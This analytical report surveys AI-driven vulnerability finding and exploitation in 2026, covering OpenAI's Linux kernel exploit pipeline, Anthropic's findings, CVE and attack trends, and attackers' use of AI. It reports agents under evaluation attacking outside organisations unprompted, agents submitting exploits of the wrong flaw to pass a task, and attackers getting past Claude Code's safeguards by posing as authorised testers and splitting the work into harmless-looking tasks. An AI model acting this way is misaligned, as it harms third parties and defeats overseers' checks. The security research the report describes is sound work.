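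Security professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. According to *SoK*, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings in a larger check in May, leaving about 165 unconfirmed. Anthropic published this figure itself, and it may not apply to the thousands of findings that nobody outside had assessed, because in April Anthropic had its own agents sort the findings and sent reviewers the most severe first. Still, a reader of these reports would have had about one wrong report for every ten right ones, compared with fifty wrong reports for every right one in Heelan's results.

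### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a much larger search of the latest Linux kernel, looking for *local* privilege escalation, in which an attacker who can already run programs on a machine gains root access (full control of it). The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) divides the work into five stages, the first four of which were done by agents.

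The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. A group of agents picked out the parts that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach. That left 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*. Other agents searched this code and found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

*Validation.* Triage agents tried to trigger each of the 2,308 candidates in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 (74.7%) within 30 hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of the candidates they could not reproduce came from incorrect analysis by the model, which would be about 18 candidates.

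Agents then attacked machines that ran a common Linux distribution with its standard protections on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, they produced 1,169 exploits that gave root access and 291 demonstrations of information leaks. Several exploits could use the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct flaws. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* adds that OpenAI grouped the exploits by the patch each one needed. The total could therefore be too high if one flaw received two different patches, or too low if one broad patch fixed several flaws.

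The agents wrote a fix for each flaw. They were instructed to run automatic checks on the fix, follow the style of the surrounding code and look for variants of the same mistake nearby.

*Human review.* Security researchers checked the exploits, patches and severity ratings before they sent anything to the kernel's maintainers.

It is unclear how many of the 948 flaws were new. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, maintainers had fixed 61, had fixes waiting for another 43, and were discussing 299 in public. Help Net Security presents this as a fast response by the maintainers, while TechRadar takes the 61 fixes as a sign that not every flaw was new. Both may be partly right, because OpenAI had begun sending reports while other researchers were sending theirs.

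In an earlier run, the agents reported 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used a different zero-day from the one the agents had to exploit. All 20 did give root access, but a maintainer who applied the accompanying patch could fix a harmless bug and leave the dangerous one open. OpenAI tightened the rules of the task and added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw. ExploitGym's judge detected the same behaviour in its benchmark.

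### From July to October

Enter.co reports that OpenAI used its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar run in July. After the October run, OpenAI also tried the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened Linux kernel that Google offers as a target to researchers. It exposes less of its code to ordinary users.

| Run | Root exploits | Cost in API credits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
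| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October, standard kernel | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| Adapted kernelCTF | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

The October run produced 5.7 times as many exploits as the July run for 2.4 times the money. The extra spending is unlikely to explain such a large increase. If agents followed the pattern that Böhme and Falk found for fuzzers, 2.4 times the effort would have added only slightly more new flaws than a doubling would. A better model or a better pipeline could explain the increase. OpenAI changed at least the rules and checks as it went along, and the kernel was also newer. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to run the old model in the new pipeline on the same code.

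Help Net Security uses the July figure of 166 differently, as the size of a sample of exploits in which the agents had used ten techniques that outside experts had never seen. The sample may have been the July exploits, or one of the two accounts may have mixed up the numbers. The 24 exploits from GPT-5.5-Cyber that OpenAI announced in June are less useful for comparison because The Hacker News describes the five-stage pipeline as new since then.

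The kernelCTF result is in some ways the most impressive. The 21 exploits took 112 hours, while the official programme had accepted only 26 from human and other researchers in all of 2026. Hardening left far fewer flaws for the agents to find, but the average cost per exploit was only about a quarter higher than on the standard kernel. This comparison is tentative because OpenAI spent 37 times less on this target, and the next 21 exploits might have cost much more.

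### What the cost leaves out

OpenAI divides the whole $1,213,430 by the 948 flaws. The resulting average is slightly too high in one respect, because the money also paid for the 291 demonstrations of leaks and for the patches. In most other respects, it is too low as a measure of what the exploits cost to produce.

The average covers only API credits, which pay for use of the model. It leaves out the salaries of the people who designed the pipeline, the earlier runs they learned from, and the human review. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour needed four hours to check an exploit, its patch and its rating, review would add $400 per flaw, or about 31%. Reviewing all 948 flaws would take 3,792 hours, or ten working days for about 47 people. The maintainers then have to examine each patch again, at their own expense.

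An attacker's costs would be different, because a criminal doesn't need patches, severity ratings or 948 flaws, and could stop after the first exploit that works. But the attacker would also need the model, and OpenAI restricts access to it. Hardwareluxx identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI first offered only to a selected group of customers. The $1,280 is therefore what OpenAI would charge for the computing, and people without access to the model can't yet get root exploits for Linux at that price.

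OpenAI also compared the cost with the prizes for such exploits. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux root exploit and TyphoonPWN $70,000, so OpenAI put a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million on the 948 exploits. No buyer would pay that, because contests offer these sums for a few scarce exploits, and a supply of 948 would end the scarcity. The estimate for kernelCTF is more realistic because it covers only 21 exploits. OpenAI expects them to earn about $1.5 million if Google accepts them all, which is 46 times what OpenAI spent on credits.

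TechRadar wrote that OpenAI's announcement read like guerrilla marketing for an unnamed model. This is a fair criticism of the bounty figures but a weaker one of the exploit count, because an exploit either gives root access on the test machine or fails, and the kernel's maintainers receive the reports. OpenAI's interest in promoting the model is more likely to have affected which runs it published.

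### A scale for autonomy and correctness

Results like these are hard to compare. Heelan chose the code and named the type of error, Anthropic gave its agents a one-paragraph request, and OpenAI built a pipeline with several specialised groups of agents. *SoK* offers a common scale for such work, based on how much a human still had to do and how often the results were right.

Its autonomy scale resembles the levels that car engineers use for automated driving.

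| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out particular steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human help |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

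Having a person check the finished results does not lower the autonomy level. A separate scale, C0 to C3, measures *correctness*, the share of delivered results that the recipient or an independent reviewer judges correct. At C0 most results are wrong, and the system gets no credit for its autonomy. At C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if no expert rate has been published. C3 requires the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. Heelan's test of o3 would probably rate A2 and C0, because he specified the search and most of the reports were wrong.

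Correctness here measures only the reports a system delivers, not the flaws it misses. A tool that delivers ten reports, nine of them right, can reach C2 even if the program has a thousand other flaws. The researchers chose this measure because anyone can check the delivered reports, while the missed flaws in real software are unknown. It suits maintainers who worry about wasted time, but someone who wants to know whether a program is now safe needs to know how many flaws the system missed.

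The survey rates four tasks and separates them by who can use the system. It also grades the evidence. The lowest grade is for results that rest on the developer's word, the next for results with details that others can check, and the highest for results that an independent party has confirmed. By November 2026 the best systems had reached these levels:

| Task | Selected partners | Anyone who signs up | Open-weight |
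|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Confirm a flaw | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Write a fix | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A4, C1 (inferred) |
| Check a fix | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 |

Systems that only a developer's own staff can use are rated at least as high as those available to partners. They are rated A5 at C1 for finding and confirming flaws because, in incidents in 2026, agents under evaluation attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

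The map also dates each level. Systems reached A4 for finding flaws around June 2025, when companies judged 72% of the 886 reports they had reviewed from an agent called XBOW to be genuine. XBOW had sent 1,060 reports, and some were still open. Even if every open report had turned out to be wrong, about 60% of the total would have been genuine, so the C1 rating would still hold. An agent that searched Android applications reached expert precision in August 2025. Both dates are months before Mythos Preview, the first system to reach C3. The survey found no expert correctness in fixes by unattended agents until September 2026, although Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025.

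Some of the table's ratings rest on limited evidence. The C2 rating for open-weight models comes from a test on a single codebase, in which 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were correct. The C2 rating for writing fixes depends on OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for its partners, where only 0.53% of fixes were withdrawn. People withdraw a fix when it breaks something, but they may never notice one that leaves part of the flaw open. In the survey's count of only those results with checkable details or outside confirmation, the date for A4 in finding flaws moved from June to August 2025, and the number of the 16 ratings at A4 or above fell from 14 to 13.

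### AI agents as judges of the evidence

AI also helped make the map. The collection contained more than 53,000 sources, too many for six people to read, so language models screened them, read 1,100 of the most relevant in full, and recorded a level, a date and a supporting quotation for each result. A script confirmed that 99.6% of the quotations appeared word for word in their sources. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the recorded level.

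Two of the authors then checked the ratings by rating the 16 most recent combinations of task and access themselves. They agreed with the AI agents on the autonomy level of only ten. They wrote down their preferences as rules, had the agents rate everything again, and reviewed the new map. This time they agreed with the agents on 15 of the 16, and on 90% of the individual steps they kept. The two authors agreed with each other on 88%.

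The improvement from ten to 15 comes partly from the method. In the second round, the authors reviewed answers that agents had produced under the authors' rules, and it is easier to accept a plausible rating than to arrive at the same one independently. Two people still reviewed the final ratings, which is more review than most collections of vendor claims get. Anthropic's Claude models scored the evidence, some of which was about Claude. The authors asked one agent to argue for higher ratings and another for lower ones, then gave both proposals to a third agent without saying which agent had made each. This reduces the risk of a one-sided result, but all three agents ran on the same model. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

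### What maintainers received

For years, maintainers of popular projects struggled with poor AI-generated security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl and offered rewards for reports of security flaws, complained in 2025 that language models had produced a flood of convincing but worthless ones. According to *SoK*, only about 5% of curl's reports that year proved correct, and the project ended its rewards in January 2026. If each report takes an hour to assess, a maintainer at that rate spends 20 hours for every real flaw.

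By October 2026, Stenberg was describing many high-quality reports, mostly about flaws of low and medium severity. At the cryptographic library wolfSSL, the share of reports that were confirmed reached 97%. The difference between 5% and 97% reflects the senders as well as the models. Anyone seeking a reward could ask a chatbot for a flaw in curl and email the answer unchecked, while Anthropic and OpenAI had people check their reports before sending them. A better model helps only if the sender uses it to test the claim, and senders could have caught many of the worthless reports of 2025 by running the program once.

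A test run doesn't catch every mistake, because some reports depend on conditions that don't hold in real use. Suppose the clinic's document server rejected long titles before they reached the preview code. An agent could still write a small program that passes a 5,000-character title directly to the preview code. The code would crash, and a crash detector would correctly report a memory error. But nobody could attack the clinic this way, because no uploaded file with a title that long would reach the preview code. Other reports depend on the attacker already having the administrator's password, or having changed a setting that only the administrator can change.

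Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms among the memory errors in FFmpeg, thanks to such a detector. The detector shows that an error is real, but a person still has to decide whether an attacker can reach it and whether it matters. OpenAI's exploitation stage is a stricter test for the flaws it covers, because each exploit had to start from an ordinary account on a standard machine and end with root access. This left the agents little room to assume conditions that would make an attack easier. The 1,724 flaws that the agents only reproduced passed a weaker test.

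### Searching where people expected flaws

The large searches focused on places where security experts already expected flaws. Anthropic's agents started with the files that looked most likely to contain them, and OpenAI's agents left out 93% of the kernel. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, partly because their team knew how to check them. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it makes the average cost per flaw look lower than it would in a search of everything. The results are also uninformative about flaws in unusual places and logic errors that don't cause a crash.

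Human experts would probably have made many of the same findings with more time. The result is still striking because OpenBSD's developers had 27 years to find the flaw in their network code, which is among the first places an auditor would look. The agents could find flaws by persistently rereading familiar code with care, without an original idea about where to search.

People outside the large AI companies have also used AI to find flaws, on a smaller scale. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports that Xint Code used a language model to search the kernel for "about an hour" and found a flaw that led to a reliable root exploit across Linux distributions. The hour probably leaves out much of the work before and after the search, and people rarely report searches that find nothing.

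Agents can also widen a search by setting up older tools. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points and new kinds of test files. The engineers set the goals and refined the instructions, and the model used records of which code the fuzzers had reached to target code they had not. The lab took less than a day to build. Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI on the project, estimates that building it by hand would have taken its engineers at least several weeks. Fuzzers could already search unexpected places with little effort per test, but people had to do this setup work first.

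## What records of disclosures and attacks show

When the maintainers of the clinics' document server publish their fix, an authorised organisation issues a *CVE record*, an entry with its own identifier in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. A small proportion of flaws are also added to a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, such as the one CISA keeps for US agencies, after investigators find that someone has used them in an attack.

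Both the number of disclosed flaws and the number of those that attackers used rose sharply in 2026, but the share that attackers used changed little. Most of the data on how soon attacks follow disclosure show no trend, although one well-known series seems to show attackers getting much faster.

### More records, mostly from the owners of code

*SoK* counted records in the public CVE list as of 31 October 2026. It found 39,638 published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, or 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Google's count rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The two counts differ, possibly because they treat withdrawn records or publication dates differently, but both at least doubled during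 the year.

The number of records depends partly on who issues them and how readily. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft account for two thirds of the increase. But about two thirds of the largest issuers published more records than before, and the total rose for every class of flaw, so policy changes at a few organisations can't explain the whole increase.

Companies and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of only 1.6. *SoK* infers that the owners of code have gained the most from AI-based searching so far. This is plausible, since an owner can search all its code and fix what it finds without persuading anyone else.

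Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. In the first ten months of 2026, 2,290 records named an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in 2025. The difference is about 4% of the overall increase. Most records name no tool, so the true share must be higher, but it could be 10% or 80%. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) adds that AI's finds are also undercounted because large cloud companies often fix the flaws that AI finds in their own services without requesting a CVE record.

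### Severe flaws, old flaws and new finders

Many of the extra records describe severe flaws, which *SoK* defines as those with a CVSS score of 7 or above. The severe share rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. *SoK* reports a 2026 share of 57% when recalculated with the 2025 mix of issuers, which suggests the rise was not just a change in who issues records. With the same adjustment, the share had already risen from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, so part of the latest rise may continue an older trend.

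Google's researchers found that half of the flaws they identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. In *SoK*, however, records that name an AI system were about as likely to be severe as other records from the same issuers. Both results can be true if people mostly point AI at exposed servers and other sensitive software, because its findings would then be more severe than the average flaw but similar to what anyone else finds in that software. Google's researchers think the choice of targets explains much of their result.

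*SoK* measured the age of bugs in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases, counting from the release that introduced each bug to its fix. From July to October 2026, the monthly number of severe bugs that were at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times the 2025 figure.

Most of this increase came from the overall rise in records, so it overstates the change in what people are finding. The share of old bugs among dated records grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the kernel, the age is also known for only 2% to 3% of records. Still, the result is what one would expect if new tools were finding flaws that years of audits and fuzzing had missed, as Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD.

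The 2026 records credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 in the same months of 2025, although only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. This is some of the best public evidence that finding flaws now takes less expertise, but experienced researchers who work under new names also count as first-time finders, and the credits don't show who used AI.

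### How long fixes take

The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, reports them to vendors and gives each vendor 120 days to release a fix. It publishes the date of each report and release, so outsiders can calculate the time between them. *SoK* sampled 1,417 of the initiative's 14,738 advisories, spread across the quarters since 2016. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year, including 2026.

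A 120-day deadline probably helps keep the median just below 120 days. No advisory in the sample credits an AI system, so the sample shows how vendors handled reports not credited to AI while the number of AI findings grew. Vendors did not slow down noticeably. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

Chrome's developers have become slightly faster at fixing flaws that outsiders report. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may more often include a working proof or concern flaws that are easier to fix.

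Both series count only flaws that somebody fixed. The share of reports that lead to a fix varies much more, and it seems to depend on how the finder submits them.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Part of the owner's normal work* | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| *Selected reports to outside maintainers* | | | |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
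| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| *Bulk reports to outside maintainers* | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up for it. Syzbot does similar work on the Linux kernel. Syzbot's figures are from 2019 to 2023, so maintainers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed for 90 days even before language models wrote any.

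The low shares for 2026 partly reflect how recently the reports arrived. Except where the table gives a 90-day period, the figures are totals at one date, so a report sent last week counts the same as one sent last year. The programmes also differ in how many of their reports are correct and how severe the flaws are. Ignoring a harmless bug would lower the share without endangering anyone.

Even so, 4,458 reports in Anthropic's two rows had no fix as of early November 2026, which is enough to cause concern. Some may be wrong or unimportant, but someone else with a similar model could find many of the others. By contrast, Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft used AI on their own code and shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. Maintainers' time to write, test and release fixes now appears to be scarcer than findings.

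### How many flaws attackers use

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers both disclosures and attacks, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. An increase that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the counts are more uneven because attackers sometimes use several flaws in one campaign.

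Yet attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Dividing Google's monthly average for 2025 by the monthly disclosures in *SoK* gives a share of roughly 0.27% for that year. The numbers of attacked and disclosed flaws both grew, while the ratio between them hardly changed. Anyone who quotes only the share could miss a large increase in attacks.

The share for 2026 will also rise as attackers start exploiting flaws that became public in the summer. It depends heavily on whose count is used. VulnCheck recorded 884 exploited flaws for 2025, about seven times Google's figure, but its list is broader and includes flaws disclosed in earlier years.

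Zero-days account for part of the increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month over the first eight months of 2026. August had 22, which implies that the other seven months averaged about 9.4, only slightly above the 2025 level. Google's researchers caution that vendors' disclosure schedules and single campaigns can easily move such small monthly numbers.

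They suggest that most of the growth came from n-days. Their rounded averages narrowly support this. If the total includes every zero-day, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which is 60% of the overall increase. The researchers speculate that n-days grew because AI helps attackers study patches and published proofs of concept.

The flaws that attackers use have also become more dangerous. Google's group rated 28 of the exploited flaws as high risk in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Attackers had more high-risk flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to ITPro.

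### How fast attacks follow

Three series measure speed in different ways.

| Data | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | CVE record | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Public exploit collections | CVE record | First public exploit code | Median of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, then 5 days in 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 and about −7 days in 2025 |

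*SoK* calculated the first two. For the CISA series, it used flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. Each year, CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, again with no trend. Public exploit code took slightly longer to appear in 2026 than before.

Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, seem to show attackers exploiting flaws much sooner, but the mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. This is because attackers use some flaws before a patch exists, and each of those counts as a negative number of days. For example, if attackers used eight flaws three days after the patch and two flaws 47 days before it, the mean would be (8 × 3 − 2 × 47)/10 = −7 days, but the median would be three days after the patch.

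Attackers can't make the mean negative just by turning patches into exploits faster. If the attackers in this example needed no time to do so, the mean would fall only from −7 to −9.4 days, and without the two zero-days it would stop at zero. A drop below zero means the sample contains more zero-days than before, or that attackers used them for longer before the patch. One attack that began 312 days early, the average that Bilge and Dumitraş found, would lower the mean for 100 flaws by about three days.

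Most of the decline in Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit also came too early for AI to have caused it. The mean had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. The series is good evidence that defenders can no longer count on having two months after a patch before attacks begin, but it is much weaker evidence about what changed in 2025.

The CISA series measures when the agency listed a flaw, which may be days after the first attack. Its median of 2 to 5 days also can't fall much further, and it can stay the same while many attacks speed up. For example, if the delays for five flaws are 0, 1, 3, 20 and 60 days, halving the two longest leaves the median at 3.

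The median time from disclosure to attack could even rise if attackers start choosing different flaws. If AI made it worthwhile for criminals to attack flaws they used to ignore, and they attacked each one a week after disclosure, those cases would raise a median that had been under a week, although attackers had never exploited such flaws so quickly. A better test would follow similar flaws over several years, including those that nobody attacked.

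### Attackers who used AI

Individual cases show what some attackers can do, and they are the only direct evidence of AI in attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each intrusion.

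The attackers told the model it was doing authorised security testing and divided their work into small tasks that looked harmless alone. An attack divided this way can get past a check that approves an agent's actions one at a time. The attackers relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and the model sometimes claimed to have working passwords that it didn't have. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave them little technical detail to check.

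*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group six months later, in May, describes the first apparent zero-day exploit from an AI model. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and believes it may have stopped the campaign before it began.

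They had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained long teaching-style comments, tidy textbook code and an invented CVSS score, which are good signs that a model wrote it. These features are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw gives some support to the claim that a model helped find it, because the developers had built a mistaken exception into the login rule, and fuzzers miss this kind of logic error while language models can sometimes spot it by reading the code.

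In September 2026, Google's group had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November the group's researchers had found one, a framework called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The framework compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person approving the steps.

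The server also held data stolen from victims, but some of it could have come from ordinary break-ins, because the server contained scripts for guessing passwords. Records on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. A comment in the settings described the project as a "pilot". The find shows that someone ran such a system against real targets. Google's researchers have not published its success rate, which would be better evidence of the danger.

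Other attackers use AI for parts of the work or adapt free tools that agents can run. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of these tools, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes an August attack on PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Attackers were attacking on a large scale four days after two flaws in the program became public. They apparently used language models to write and test exploits and to choose targets. The four-day gap is within the usual 2 to 5 days for flaws in CISA's catalogue.

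*SoK* also cites the company Gambit Security, which reported in September that autonomous agents were breaking into hundreds of online shops for about $25 each. If that figure is right, attacks on small shops could be profitable even when few of them yield much. Gambit Security sells protection against such attacks, and the figure needs independent confirmation.

Agents have also attacked outside systems without criminals directing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

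### What disclosure gives to attackers

AI can also help attackers who don't use it. An agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let anyone run commands on the system without logging in. After the flaw became public in 2026, one group of attackers used it within four days, and five more followed within seven. Help Net Security reports that they stole data and installed further malicious software.

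In this case AI found the flaw, but the published account doesn't show that the attackers used AI. They might have exploited it the same way if a person had found it. Google's researchers treat such attacks on AI-found flaws as an early sign, not an established trend. The case shows how finding more flaws can increase attacks even if attackers' methods stay the same, because attackers have more published flaws to use.

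In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks. The flaw was in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, and someone was already trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. One case can't establish a new rate of rediscovery, because even at Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.7% a year, other people would rediscover about seven in every 1,000 flaws within six weeks.

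The release of patches for two PHP flaws on 21 October led to hundreds of supposed exploits appearing online that didn't work, and security staff had to check each one. Such code could also mislead anyone who measures attackers' speed by when the first exploit appears on a public website.

### Why more discovery has not clearly sped up attacks

The simplest explanation is that defenders absorbed the extra findings. That can explain why fixes still arrive on time, but not why attackers would leave so many unpatched systems alone. Large vendors fixed many more flaws in their own code, and the Zero Day Initiative's figures show no general slowdown. But most bulk reports to outside maintainers have no fix yet, and many organisations are slow to install the fixes that exist. *SoK* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

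Attackers may also lag behind the AI companies. The strongest models for writing exploits were available only to selected partners for much of 2026, and Google's researchers describe the cost of good models and computing power as one of attackers' main obstacles. Some attackers avoid that cost by stealing access. In several break-ins that Mandiant investigated, they ran up more than $100,000 of AI charges on a victim's account in a single day.

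The public records can't yet rule out a lag, because they end too early. *SoK*'s 2026 figure for CISA's catalogue includes only records published up to mid-July, to give attackers time to act on each flaw. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, was released in August, and Google's researchers reported exploit_agent in November. A flat trend up to July is therefore weak evidence about what attackers can do with those tools.

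Attackers' lack of interest in AI is a less likely reason. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now probably uses it in some way. But using AI to write a convincing email or sort stolen passwords would not change the time from disclosure to attack. Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

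Many attackers have easier ways in than a new flaw. They can guess or steal a password, or exploit a known flaw (an n-day) on one of the many systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. Hultquist told reporters that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. N-days also suit language models, which need to read only the old code, the new code and the patch notes rather than search a whole program.

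This explanation has the most support. It fits the tiny share of flaws that attackers use, the growth in attacks on n-days, and the exploit_agent framework, which worked from patches. It also fits Florêncio and Herley's argument that attackers ignore any target that costs more than it returns. But it offers defenders only limited reassurance, because closing the cheap routes would give attackers more reason to pay for new flaws, which AI has made cheaper.

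Catalogues can miss attacks. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that someone exploited it. Google's group tracked 90 zero-days for 2025, but it counts only those that somebody has detected and disclosed, and it warns that its figures may not reflect all exploitation. Attackers have used some zero-days for more than two years before disclosure, so a few now in use may not appear in the data until 2028. Attacks on a company's private software may never appear, because such software rarely gets CVE records.

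ITPro asked Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam why zero-day attacks had risen so little. He suggested that either models aren't yet good enough to find important zero-days in widely used software, or governments and brokers are finding many and keeping them secret. He thought the second explanation less likely because so many researchers are searching with the same tools. The results from OpenBSD and the Linux kernel count against the first explanation, at least for the strongest models. His reason for doubting the second holds only if defenders would find the same flaws and fix them.

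Missed attacks are probably not the whole explanation. Current AI attack tools send a lot of traffic and leave recognisable code behind, which makes them easier to detect. Google's researchers expect the tools to become harder to detect as they improve.

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The exploit_agent framework ran without human involvement, but it used known flaws in common web applications, so whether it counts as "advanced" is debatable. In May 2026, the NCSC published guidance on the number of fixes, *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. *SoK* cites its advice to isolate systems that can't be patched. For systems that can be patched, the records suggest that organisations will have more than twice as many flaws to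 deal with as in 2025, and that attacks on the few that matter most will often begin within days.

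## How far defences depend on a limited attacker

No organisation can install every fix the day it comes out, and no fix exists for a flaw that only an attacker knows about. Other defences have to limit what an attacker can do with unpatched flaws. Some of these defences only take up the attacker's time, which is less of an obstacle when AI agents do the work.

### Tedious or impossible

Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rely on friction to weaken once attackers run language models on a large scale, and hard barriers to remain important. One of their experiments shows both kinds of defence. Mythos Preview had to turn patched flaws in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine. A kernel check made this harder by blocking it from reading much of the memory it needed, but the model worked out which kinds of memory the check allows and found the missing addresses there. The exploit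 took less than a day and cost under $2,000. It also needed a network administration permission that most hardened machines withhold, and on those machines it would have failed however long the model worked on it.

A hard barrier can also work as designed and still not stop an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of W^X, a rule that memory can be writable or executable but never both, so an attacker cannot write new code into memory and run it. Mythos Preview's attack on the FreeBSD operating system instead rearranged pieces of code already in the kernel. Enter.co reports that five of the new techniques OpenAI's agents used in their October search of Linux were "data-only". Such attacks change the kernel's data, such as the record of which user is the administrator, and need no new code.

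In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an outsider could trigger over the network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. When the model started from an ordinary account on the machine, however, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

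### What an ordinary account is worth

Based on their kernel search, OpenAI's researchers advise treating a low-privilege account on an unpatched operating system as equivalent to full control for a well-resourced attacker, at least in the near and medium term, Help Net Security reports. For example, if a criminal steals the password to a receptionist's ordinary account on a clinic's unpatched Linux server, the clinic should assume that the criminal can read and change everything on that server.

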